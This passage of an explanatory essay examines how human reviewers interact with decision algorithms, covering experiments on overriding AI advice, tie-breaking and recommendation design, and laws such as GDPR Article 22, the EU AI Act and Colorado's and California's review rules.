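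The researchers simulated the procedure on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI and calculated what the procedure would have decided. They compared the results with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice and kept the final say. The tie-breaking procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with an average of 4.45.

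This gain came at the price of accepting more of the AI's mistakes.

| When the AI disagreed with the first person's answer | Person advised by AI | Second person breaking the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: share of cases in which its answer prevailed | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: share of cases in which the decision rejected its answer | 80% | 47% |

The advised people mostly kept their own answers whether or not the AI was right, so in these datasets their reluctance to change their answers was a bigger problem than anchoring on the AI's. The second person had no earlier answer to defend, but often got the same cases wrong as the AI.

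Over all cases, including those where the first person agreed with the AI, the procedure cut the false override rate by about 10 percentage points and the catch rate by about 12. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, this means about 80 fewer harmful overrides and 27 fewer corrective ones per 1,000 cases. (These figures come from a separate statistical model and don't exactly match the 4.45 points.) The procedure improves accuracy, but it would be a bad choice for a hospital that considered accepting an AI's mistake more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a right answer.

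The procedure is a majority vote among two people and an AI, with the second person voting only if needed. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* each person's, and assume that their mistakes are unrelated. The procedure's accuracy is then

*h*² + 2*ah*(1 − *h*)

The first term covers the cases that both people get right, and the second those that the AI and exactly one person get right. This exceeds the AI's own accuracy only if

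*a* / (1 − *a*) < (*h* / (1 − *h*))²

If people are right 75% of the time, their odds of being right are three to one. The procedure then beats the AI only if the AI's odds are below nine to one, an accuracy of less than 90%. If people are right 60% of the time, the limit is about 69%. People and AI often fail on the same cases, which usually lowers the real limit. In the datasets where people with advice did worse than the AI alone, the procedure narrowed the gap but did not close it.

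The procedure needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A hospital could reserve its best diagnosticians for these cases. Across the five datasets in which the same people worked with and without AI, pairing a weak first reader with a strong tie-breaker raised accuracy by 17 points over giving the weak reader advice, while pairing a strong reader with a weak tie-breaker lowered it by about three points.

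People who saw the AI's explanations were still usually less accurate than the tie-breaking procedure. Berger, Analytis and colleagues compared the two 16 times, and the procedure was more accurate in 11 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time, so a second person's answer was close to chance.

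Real staff may behave differently from study participants whose answers researchers combined afterwards. A first reader who knows that a colleague will settle any disagreement has less reason to work hard. The second reader will know that the case is disputed, even if nobody tells her which side the AI took.

### Allowing only small changes

People sometimes reject an algorithm because they have seen it make a mistake, even if they have also seen it make fewer mistakes than people do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would use an imperfect model more if they could change its forecasts a little.

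In the first of four experiments, 288 people predicted how high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, on a scale from 1 to 100. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew missed by 17.5 points on average. The model was chosen by 32% of those who could not change its forecasts, 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to ten points, and 73% of those who could change ten of the 20 forecasts by any amount. The two groups that could make changes forecast more accurately than the group that could not, mainly because more of them used the model.

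The size of the permitted change hardly affected whether people chose the model. In another experiment, about 70% chose it whether they could adjust its forecasts by up to ten points, five or two, compared with 47% of those who could make no changes. People who chose the model used only about half of the adjustment they were allowed. But letting people make unlimited changes to half of the forecasts did not reliably improve accuracy. When Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different task and 1,040 people, allowing these changes again made the model more popular, but forecasts were no better than when people could not change the model.

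The adjustments did not make the model more accurate. In the first round of the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people to a method instead of letting them choose. Those who had to use the model unchanged did best, and those who could adjust it freely did significantly worse. But adjusting did make people more tolerant of the model's errors. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust it.

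Allowing small adjustments therefore helps an organisation whose staff would otherwise ignore the algorithm, but it does not improve accuracy if the organisation can simply apply the algorithm's forecasts. It also works only for numbers such as prices, forecasts and risk estimates, since a judge must either accept or reject a recommendation to detain someone.

A limit on the size of changes may also rule out the most useful ones. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments reduced forecasting errors, while their small ones were unnecessary. The experts knew about unusual events that the software did not account for, whereas the participants predicting test scores saw the same nine facts as the model. If a merchant knows that a promotion will sell another 40 units, permission to add two is of little use to her. Her employer might do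 better to limit the number of changes she can make but not their size, although this arrangement did badly when people had no private information.

### Reviewers who never find out

People can also go on overriding a good algorithm without being especially averse to it, because overriding it prevents them from learning how good it is. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) analyse a mathematical model of a decision-maker who supervises a machine and learns about it from experience. Suppose the machine recommends a biopsy and the doctor thinks the growth is harmless. The biopsy would show who was right, but if she overrides the recommendation, nobody examines the tissue and her opinion of the machine doesn't change.

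De Véricourt and Gurkan call this *verification bias*. It is the selective labels problem as the reviewer experiences it, and it can keep her from ever reaching the right conclusion. In some conditions, she never makes up her mind about the machine and keeps overruling it regularly without dismissing it altogether. In others, she may come to believe that the machine is better than she is when it is not. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, points out that systematic overriding need not come from mistrust. An outsider could not tell from her override rate whether she mistrusts the machine.

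The model is theoretical, so it shows how learning could fail but not how often it does. The doctor in the model also tries to make the best choice for each patient, and she never orders a biopsy just to find out whether the machine was right. Most people would consider not ordering biopsies for that purpose proper.

The natural remedy is to tell reviewers how their cases turned out, but most research on people and AI has left this out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. Only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

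People and AI together did 0.17 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone when people received no feedback, and 0.12 better when they did, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger in experiments where the AI explained its answers. There, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse without feedback and 0.30 better with it. However, only 24 of the 370 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and the true effect in those conditions could be zero or below.

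One plausible reason is that people have to learn how well an explanation indicates whether a prediction is right. A clinician who sees which part of an X-ray influenced a prediction cannot know at first whether that kind of highlighting usually accompanies a right answer, but she might after 50 cases with known results. This would help to account for how little explanations have done in experiments where participants never found out whether they were right.

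But none of the 74 papers randomly varied whether people received feedback, so the experiments that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. Feedback also did not stop Dell'Acqua's recruiters from overriding a near-perfect tool. Those who used it learned the right answer after each of eight practice applications, then overrode about one in seven of its recommendations. Eight cases may be too few, or the recruiters may have learned about the tool without learning to doubt their own judgment.

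Reviewers lack feedback, and it is difficult to give them any, because the outcome of the decision not taken is often unknown. An institution could train them on old cases with known outcomes, but past bail cases contain no outcomes for people whom judges detained. It could also follow the algorithm in a random share of the cases where the reviewer would overrule it, as the car-parts retailer did in some of its stores. This is acceptable for slow-selling parts, but a hospital could hardly justify ordering unnecessary biopsies to give reviewers feedback.

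### Giving advice only where it helps

The remedies so far are meant to change the reviewer or the order in which she works. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) changed the recommendations instead. If people override some recommendations for good reasons, designers can anticipate those overrides and choose the recommendations that work best for the remaining cases.

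In their online experiment, 1,083 people decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Either fact alone, used perfectly, would give the right decision 76% of the time. Every participant could see an explanation of the algorithm's rule and a chart showing how the two facts together determined who was good.

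A standard algorithm recommends whatever is right for most applicants of each type, so it would reject type A and hire everyone else. But most type E applicants for sales and communications were bad, and hiring type E looked reasonable only because of the engineers. Since participants already knew that every engineer was good, McLaughlin and Spiess built a second algorithm that ignored engineers and recommended rejecting type E as well. Two further versions gave no recommendation for types B and C, leaving the participant to decide from the job alone.

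| Algorithm | Recommends rejecting | No recommendation for | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 69.5% |
| Standard | A | – | 76.2% |
| Standard, with some cases left to people | A | B, C | 78.8% |
| Ignores engineers | A, E | – | 81.6% |
| Ignores engineers, with some cases left to people | A, E | B, C | 80.1% |

The algorithm that ignored engineers led to the best decisions, although anyone who followed its every recommendation would have done no better than with the standard algorithm. Participants also overrode it more often than the standard one, in 25.6% of cases compared with 19.7%. An employer who judged the two algorithms by their own accuracy, or by how often staff accepted their recommendations, would have picked the wrong one. With any of the three redesigned algorithms, people did better than either people or the algorithm alone, a result called complementarity.

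The last version in the table should have been the best, because a perfectly rational participant using it would have made only one mistake in 25. But without advice, real participants hired sales applicants about as often as such applicants were good, instead of always hiring them. This version left more decisions to participants, which gave them more room for this kind of error. They may also have found the rule too complicated.

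Understanding the algorithm's rule seems to have mattered. Of the 961 participants who received recommendations, 376 answered at least one question about their algorithm wrongly. The differences between the algorithms were larger among those who answered every question correctly, and mostly too uncertain to interpret among the rest. The researchers could not assign understanding at random, and participants who answered wrongly may have been less careful throughout. Even so, recommendations that people are supposed to override sometimes could do harm if people don't know when to do so. For example, someone who thought the advice to reject type E applied to engineers would turn away good applicants.

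The design problem was easy in the experiment because McLaughlin and Spiess knew exactly what participants knew and which applicants were good. An employer would have to work from records of what its staff decided without an algorithm. For this case, the researchers propose a rule based on mistakes. Suppose that 70% of the applicants of a certain type whom managers reject would have been good. Reversing these rejections would fix seven mistakes for every three it caused, so the algorithm should recommend hiring applicants of that type, unless reversing the managers' decisions to hire would gain even more. If reversing neither kind of decision would help on average, the algorithm should make no recommendation.

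The proposed rule relies on the assumption that people are at least as likely to take advice when they are wrong as when they are right. The tie-breaking study supports this: people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when they were wrong and 20% of the time when they were right. The greater obstacle is selective labels, because the employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

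A simpler way to use the same idea is to send people only the cases where the algorithm's confidence is low, as Jain and colleagues did in their fact-checking study. Reviewers then don't have to know when to override, because the institution decides in advance whether a person or the algorithm is likely to do better. But when the algorithm makes a mistake with high confidence, the person who might have noticed it never sees the case.

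### Making overrides harder, or limiting who can make them

Institutions also try to discourage careless overrides by requiring a written reason or a supervisor's signature, which makes it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. These rules improve accuracy only if the overrides they prevent would have caused more errors than they corrected.

There is little evidence that requiring reviewers to give reasons helps. Doctors at a Saudi hospital gave reasons for their overrides and still overrode the great majority of drug warnings, so having to enter a reason seems to be a weak deterrent. It might work better to ask reviewers to name a fact that the algorithm does not use. Similar advice on how to reason helped the forecasters whom Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong studied, but those forecasters did not have to justify themselves to anyone.

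All the screeners on Allegheny County's hotline needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory flag, so the study of the faulty scores cannot show whether this rule prevented harmful overrides or corrective ones. A supervisor is also a weaker check than the second person in the tie-breaking procedure, because she already knows what the screener and the tool concluded.

Finally, an institution could allow only reviewers with a good record to override the algorithm. Hoffman and colleagues similarly proposed restricting the hiring managers who made the most exceptions, but the number of overrides is a poor criterion by itself, because Ines and Paul overrode equally often with opposite effects on accuracy.

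Override precision is a better criterion but takes a long time to measure. An employer that knew the outcome of every case could see within a few dozen overrides that Paul was doing harm. It would need about 1,400 overrides from Ines, or nearly 15,000 cases at her rate, to be reasonably sure that she was doing good. Angelova and colleagues had the same difficulty with individual judges in their bail study. Employers can probably use records to identify the worst reviewers, but will rarely be able to prove that a particular reviewer improves on the algorithm.

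## What do laws ask of the human reviewer, and what does review achieve besides accuracy?

The main laws on human review require a reviewer who can change the decision, understands something about the system and looks at more than its output. They do not require employers to prove that a particular reviewer improves on the algorithm, which few could do.

### Authority, understanding and other information

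The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The article doesn't cover decisions that a person helps make, so regulators had to say how much involvement was enough. In 2018 guidance quoted by Green, the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data-protection regulators, said the involvement must be more than "a token gesture".

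The United Kingdom has since written a similar test into law. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act leaves most of the detail to guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, and to any regulations that ministers make.

The EU's AI Act covers high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, an amendment moved the start of the high-risk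 duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

California and Colorado both have rules on automated decisions that apply from 1 January 2027 (compared in *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). California's regulations cover systems that make significant decisions about people without human involvement. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, enacted in May 2026, covers any system whose output "materially influences" a consequential decision, and lets people who receive an adverse result ask for "meaningful human review". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) summarises what that review involves.

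| Rule | Authority | Understanding | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidance | Authority and competence to change the decision | No separate requirement | All the relevant information |
| UK test, with the regulator's guidance | Authority and competence to change the decision | Enough to interpret the output, with the help of explanations | All available information and other relevant considerations |
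| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Power to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system | The system's capacities and limits, how to interpret its output, and the risk of automation bias | No explicit requirement |
| California | Authority to make or change the decision | How to interpret and use the output | Any other relevant information |
| Colorado | Authority to approve, modify or override the decision | Training, and access to information about inputs, limitations and principal factors | Primary evidence, without defaulting to the output |

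The five rules are most similar on authority, which is the easiest of the three to grant. Bail judges and child-welfare screeners already had that authority. The rules differ more on understanding, and Colorado's version is closest to what has helped in experiments, which is knowing a model's inputs and weak spots.

The AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias has less evidence behind it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the automated system.

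Colorado's right to review also applies only where review is "commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* lists the relevant factors under the state's rules, including the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review on these grounds must support the refusal with specific evidence.

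The state's Attorney General adopted these rules on 19 November 2026, but they become final only 20 days after publication. Enforcement may begin later because xAI, an AI company, is challenging the law in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the Attorney General cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on the company's motion.

### How a reviewer changes a company's duties

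California and Colorado give companies different reasons to employ a reviewer. In California, a business that automates a significant decision must notify the people affected, and must usually offer them either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The business is exempt from these duties if a reviewer who meets the three requirements in the table takes part in the decision. A nominal reviewer would not be enough, but the exemption does not require the reviewer to improve decisions. A business whose reviewers make worse decisions than a good tool would make alone could therefore have fewer duties than one that lets the tool decide.

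Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that the state's law has no general exception for decisions that a person reviews. The Attorney General's rules presume that a score influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), a recruiter's newsletter that quotes the rules, gives the example of a manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's score. The rules presume that the score mattered, but the employer can rebut this with evidence of the manager's own review, which it could not do if the manager had simply hired the top name on the list.

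The evidence may include an independent analysis of substantial other information, the time reasonably necessary to do it, and the manager's authority and expertise. These factors come closer to the conditions of useful review than the right to overrule a score does on its own. Time seemed to matter especially in the default judgment cases.

An employer can also offer a decision that went against the score as evidence that the score did not settle the matter. This is reasonable, but it can disadvantage the applicant. Suppose a tool rates her highly and a manager rejects her anyway. If the override helps the employer show that the tool had no material influence, she may lose the explanation and review that the law would give her if the tool had influenced the rejection, even though the manager's override may have been the mistake.

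A manager's review also cannot help applicants she never considers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes an employer that ranks several hundred applications with an AI tool and interviews mainly the people at the top. The manager chooses among those she interviews, but the ranking has in effect rejected most of the others, whose files she may never open. Under Colorado's rules, this filtering may count as a material influence.

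When somebody requests a review, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to complete the review, and AI "may not assist". The ban on AI assistance prevents a second tool from approving the work of the first. It may also deprive reviewers of help that could make them more accurate, such as software that finds the relevant passage in a long file.

### Green's two conclusions

In 2022, Green surveyed 41 policies and sorted them by what they require of people. Twenty are passed or proposed laws, from places including Brazil, Kenya and South Africa, that restrict decisions made solely by machines. Many of these are modelled on the GDPR. Another 14 emphasise that a person must keep discretion, and ten of those concern risk tools in American criminal justice or the Allegheny County hotline. The remaining seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

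His first conclusion is that reviewers cannot do what these policies require. Restrictions on solely automated decisions change little in courts and child welfare, where a person already decides. Elsewhere, an agency could technically comply by adding someone to approve the machine's output. The EU's Court of Justice has since narrowed this loophole. In *SCHUFA* (2023), it held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final decision.

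Green also argues that discretion does not solve the problem, because people's overrides tend to make decisions worse. None of the seven policies precisely defined meaningful involvement. He doubts that authority or explanations improve decisions, and thinks it is very difficult for people to weigh other information independently of a score. He cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score.

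Most later evidence supports him, including Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled experiments, the study of mid-Atlantic bail judges and the test of explanations on clinicians. But his conclusion is too general. People with the final say did improve on the AI in some tasks, and knowing an algorithm's inputs helped forecasters.

His complaint about definitions is also out of date, because California and Colorado now have them. Both definitions describe how a reviewer should proceed, and a reviewer could fully meet either one and still make decisions less accurate.

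Green also concludes that human oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable and lets the people who chose them avoid responsibility. His example is Austria's public employment service, which uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers receive. The service praises the algorithm as objective and precise, but when criticized, it calls the algorithm only a "second opinion" that a person must review.

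In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument, comparing the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims companies make to improve their image. They point out that the phrase suits remote control of a machine, where an operator receives information and sends back instructions that change what the machine does. Most decision systems receive no comparable instructions, so the phrase suggests a degree of control that may not exist. The paper contains no new data.

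The evidence for this second conclusion is weaker than for the first. Official documents and public statements show that agencies defend their tools by pointing to human review, but not that they would have abandoned the tools without this defence. To establish that, researchers would need to compare similar agencies or proposals with and without a promise of review.

### State v. Loomis

Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score from a tool called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried that the tool could be inaccurate or biased, so it relied on judges' discretion and required the score to come with a list of concerns about it. To protect due process, it also held that a score could inform certain aspects of a sentence but not determine them. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court would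 have imposed the same one without the score.

Green considers this reasoning contradictory. A score is useless if it can be used only when the judge would have reached the same sentence without it, but to improve sentencing it must change some sentences, which is what troubled the court. He argues that the court should have decided whether COMPAS was good enough, and whether any such score should affect a sentence, instead of leaving both questions to the judge.

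The court could answer, in part, that a score can change a sentence without determining it, just as one witness can affect a verdict without being the only evidence. The finding that the score made no difference to Loomis's sentence need not mean that a score may never affect a sentence.

But this answer assumes that judges can control how much a score affects them. The experiments on risk scores cast doubt on that, and Green adds that people often do not notice the change in their reasoning. An appeal court could hardly detect it either if its main evidence is the judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same. The list of warnings does not help much, because a judge learns from it that scores may be wrong but not whether this defendant's score is wrong.

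### Counting how often reviewers agree

The Article 29 Working Party and the UK regulator have warned that a system's decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with it too often. A low override rate alone cannot establish that they are, since a reviewer who checks everything may have good reason to accept nearly all of an accurate system's recommendations. In some cases, though, a very low rate is strong evidence that review is not working.

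From 2014, Poland's job centres used a questionnaire and an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the result, but Niklas (2019), in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system*, reports that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. Suggested reasons include lack of time, fear of what supervisors would say and a belief that the computer was objective.

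Corrective overrides cannot outnumber overrides, so a low override rate puts a ceiling on the catch rate. If *r* is the override rate and *a* the algorithm's accuracy,

*c* ≤ *r* / (1 − *a*)

Suppose the Polish system put one person in ten into the wrong group. With an override rate of 1%, the clerks could have corrected at most a tenth of its mistakes. If it was wrong about only one person in 100, they could have corrected every mistake at the same override rate. A regulator therefore needs an estimate of the system's accuracy before drawing conclusions from how often reviewers agree with it. Such an estimate would have been hard to get in Poland, because there was no obvious way to establish which group a person really belonged in.

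The suggested reasons for the clerks' behaviour are more informative than the rate. A clerk without time to consider a case cannot review it properly, however accurate the system is. A regulator could also check whether reviewers opened the underlying documents, or plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

Making the override rate a target would be dangerous, because staff who need to show that they are independent could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random. Green objects to policies that expect frequent overrides for a related reason, arguing that if an algorithm is so poor that people must constantly correct it, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

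Poland's government abandoned the scheme after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it in 2018, not because clerks rarely overrode its results. The Tribunal held that a statute should have specified what data the job centres could collect for profiling. While the scheme ran, the clerks' authority to change results protected few people.

### Reasons for review that do not depend on accuracy

A defender of mandatory review can accept all the evidence on accuracy and still think a person should decide. Even if the sentence was correct, most people would object to a court that sentenced a defendant without letting him speak, because he has a claim to a fair procedure as well as to the right result.

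Part of this claim concerns dignity. A defendant's risk score is based on what other people with similar records did, and nothing he says can change that. A judge who listens to him treats him as somebody who can explain his actions and give reasons for a different decision. Green cites studies in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones and felt that being evaluated by an algorithm was dehumanising. These feelings do not prove the decisions were unfair, but people may reasonably care about how an institution treats them as well as its error rate.

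A hearing also lets people dispute the case against them. An applicant may know that an unpaid debt in her file belongs to somebody with the same name, but to challenge the error she needs to know what the decision was based on. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student who commented on Colorado's draft rules, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that people invited to appeal must also be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it.

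Somebody also needs to answer for the decision. A judge can give reasons, and a higher court can reject them. An official can face questions from a legislature or lose her job. An algorithm cannot be held to account in these ways, and a citizen harmed by a state decision has good reason to want a person to answer for it.

Finally, rules cannot cover every situation. Suppose a defendant missed two court dates, both while he was in hospital. A tool that counts missed dates will treat him like someone who ran away. Judges and social workers often have to balance conflicting aims, and Green accepts that individual justice needs human judgement when a decision requires ethical or contextual analysis. Such cases may be so rare that an average over thousands of decisions would barely show the benefit of human review, although it matters a great deal to the person concerned.

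These arguments show that accuracy is not the only consideration, but not how much of it an institution should give up. In the invented court of 1,000 cases, giving the judge the final say caused 40 more wrong decisions than following the algorithm. The people affected by those errors also have a claim to fair treatment, and some would be in jail because a judge misread them. Reviewers with discretion may also treat people unequally, as judges seem to have done in Kentucky's bail courts.

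An institution can sometimes provide a hearing without letting officials overrule a prediction on instinct. It could let an official correct the facts in a file and run the algorithm again. Colorado's law similarly lets people correct inaccurate personal data but not opinions, predictions or scores. An official could also explain each decision and refer unusual cases to someone with wider powers. This would preserve much of the value of a hearing with less loss of accuracy, though it would not satisfy someone who thinks a person should make the decision.

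### Who takes the blame?

The case for making a person answerable for a decision is weakest when that person has little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who operate automated systems often take the blame for failures they could do little to prevent. She compares them to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, but this protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

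One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was leaking cooling water, but an indicator in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the flow of emergency water, which made the accident worse. The design of the control room had made their mistake much more likely.

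Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The three companies that had produced the technology blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who attributed the failure to a "horrible investigation" and not the software. The detective and the commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the companies had given the officers that system.

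The detective was partly to blame. An officer who knew how unreliable the system was should have treated its match as almost worthless without other evidence, and Green accepts that a more thorough investigation was possible. This is compatible with Elish's argument, which explains how attention to operators' mistakes can hide the decisions of people with more power. Her examples show that this happens but not how often.

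Reviewers can also be protected from blame. In Kentucky, the legislature's recommendation may have protected lenient judges, whereas in Detroit, blame on the investigators protected the people who had chosen the technology. A reviewer's position in the organisation may affect who is blamed, since a judge is harder to scapegoat than a clerk or a detective.

Review serves its purposes other than accuracy only if the reviewer has real power. A reviewer who listens to an applicant but cannot act on what she says has not given her a hearing, and may have misled her into thinking she had one. A clerk who is afraid to change a result cannot exercise discretion in an unusual case. There is also little value in holding a reviewer accountable for other people's choices. If the reviewer is not morally responsible for the failure, as Sterz and colleagues' account implies, punishing her does not affect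 the people who are.

The other justifications for review therefore do not hold when reviewers lack the time, information or practical freedom to disagree. They do change what a reviewer needs to know, because she must be able to give the person affected reasons for the decision. She can give her own reasons if she has weighed the evidence herself, but if she has relied on a score, she also has to know what produced it. This need is a better argument for giving reviewers access to an algorithm's main factors than any gain in accuracy so far.

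### Proof before adoption

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would move the main burden from the reviewer to the agency that adopts an algorithm. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to publish a report that justifies the algorithm and gives evidence that any planned human review works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after the public, or a body accountable to the public, had approved the report.

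The report would first have to show that the use is acceptable. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, because making them more accurate would not remove the injustice. Good human review could make such tools harder to oppose, since their defenders could cite the review. For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

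Green would rely mostly or entirely on the algorithm if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests. He warns that too much human involvement in these cases could make decisions worse. He would have people decide alone if the decision needs a great deal of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the remaining cases, he would also have people decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

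Under Green's proposal, an agency would test how people and an algorithm work together before adopting the combination. He suggests experimenting first with laypeople, who are cheaper and easier to recruit, and then with the staff who would do the job. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring overrides, for instance for racial disparities, because judges' use of risk tools can change over time. As an example of public approval, he cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report and get the council's consent before using surveillance technology.

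In 2022, Green found no policy that required testing people and an algorithm together before adopting the algorithm. His proposal would address that gap, but it has several difficulties.

Demanding proof before an algorithm is used may favour existing practices that nobody has had to prove. If the invented court had to use judges alone while it gathered evidence, it would make 60 more mistakes per 1,000 cases than with the algorithm's advice. Green replies in part that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still pursue other reforms. That is true, but those reforms may be no better tested than the algorithm. A limited trial would make more sense than a ban on use until the evidence is complete.

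The evidence may also be hard to gather. Suppose a combination of people and an algorithm would reduce the error rate from 20% to 18%. A trial would need about 6,000 cases with the algorithm and 6,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance. The published analysis of the trial in Dane County included 1,891 cases in total. A small agency might never handle enough cases, and selective labels would leave many outcomes unknown. Several agencies with the same tool could share a trial, but differences in staff and procedures might make the result less reliable for each agency. Experiments on old cases would be easier, though people may behave differently when the decisions are real.

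Officials could also disagree about how much discretion a decision needs. The law in the mid-Atlantic city treats bail as a matter of prediction, while Cathy O'Neil sees it as a philosophical and political question. Green's scheme could therefore recommend mostly automated bail in one court and judges alone in another, depending on which view officials take. No experiment can settle that choice, which is a good reason to have a public vote on it.

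But a vote is a poor way to find out whether review works. A council may approve a popular tool on weak evidence, or one whose mistakes fall mainly on people with little political influence. Green acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to involve the public well in such decisions. Independent experts could first assess the evidence on whether review works, and elected representatives could then decide whether the use is acceptable.

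Another objection is that an agency required to show only that review increases accuracy might abolish a hearing that people value for other reasons. Green allows the meaning of improvement to depend on the decision, so an agency could set other aims too, but it should have to test those as well. If it keeps human review to give people a hearing, it could measure how many people receive reasons they can dispute, how long the reviewer spends on their objections, and how often she changes a decision when the facts in the file turn out to be wrong.

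Colorado's rules take a small step in this direction by requiring employers to produce evidence of what a reviewer did. This evidence concerns a decision already made, and employers need it mainly to show that a tool had no material influence. Employers do not have to show, before or after they start using the tool, that their reviewers catch more mistakes than they introduce.
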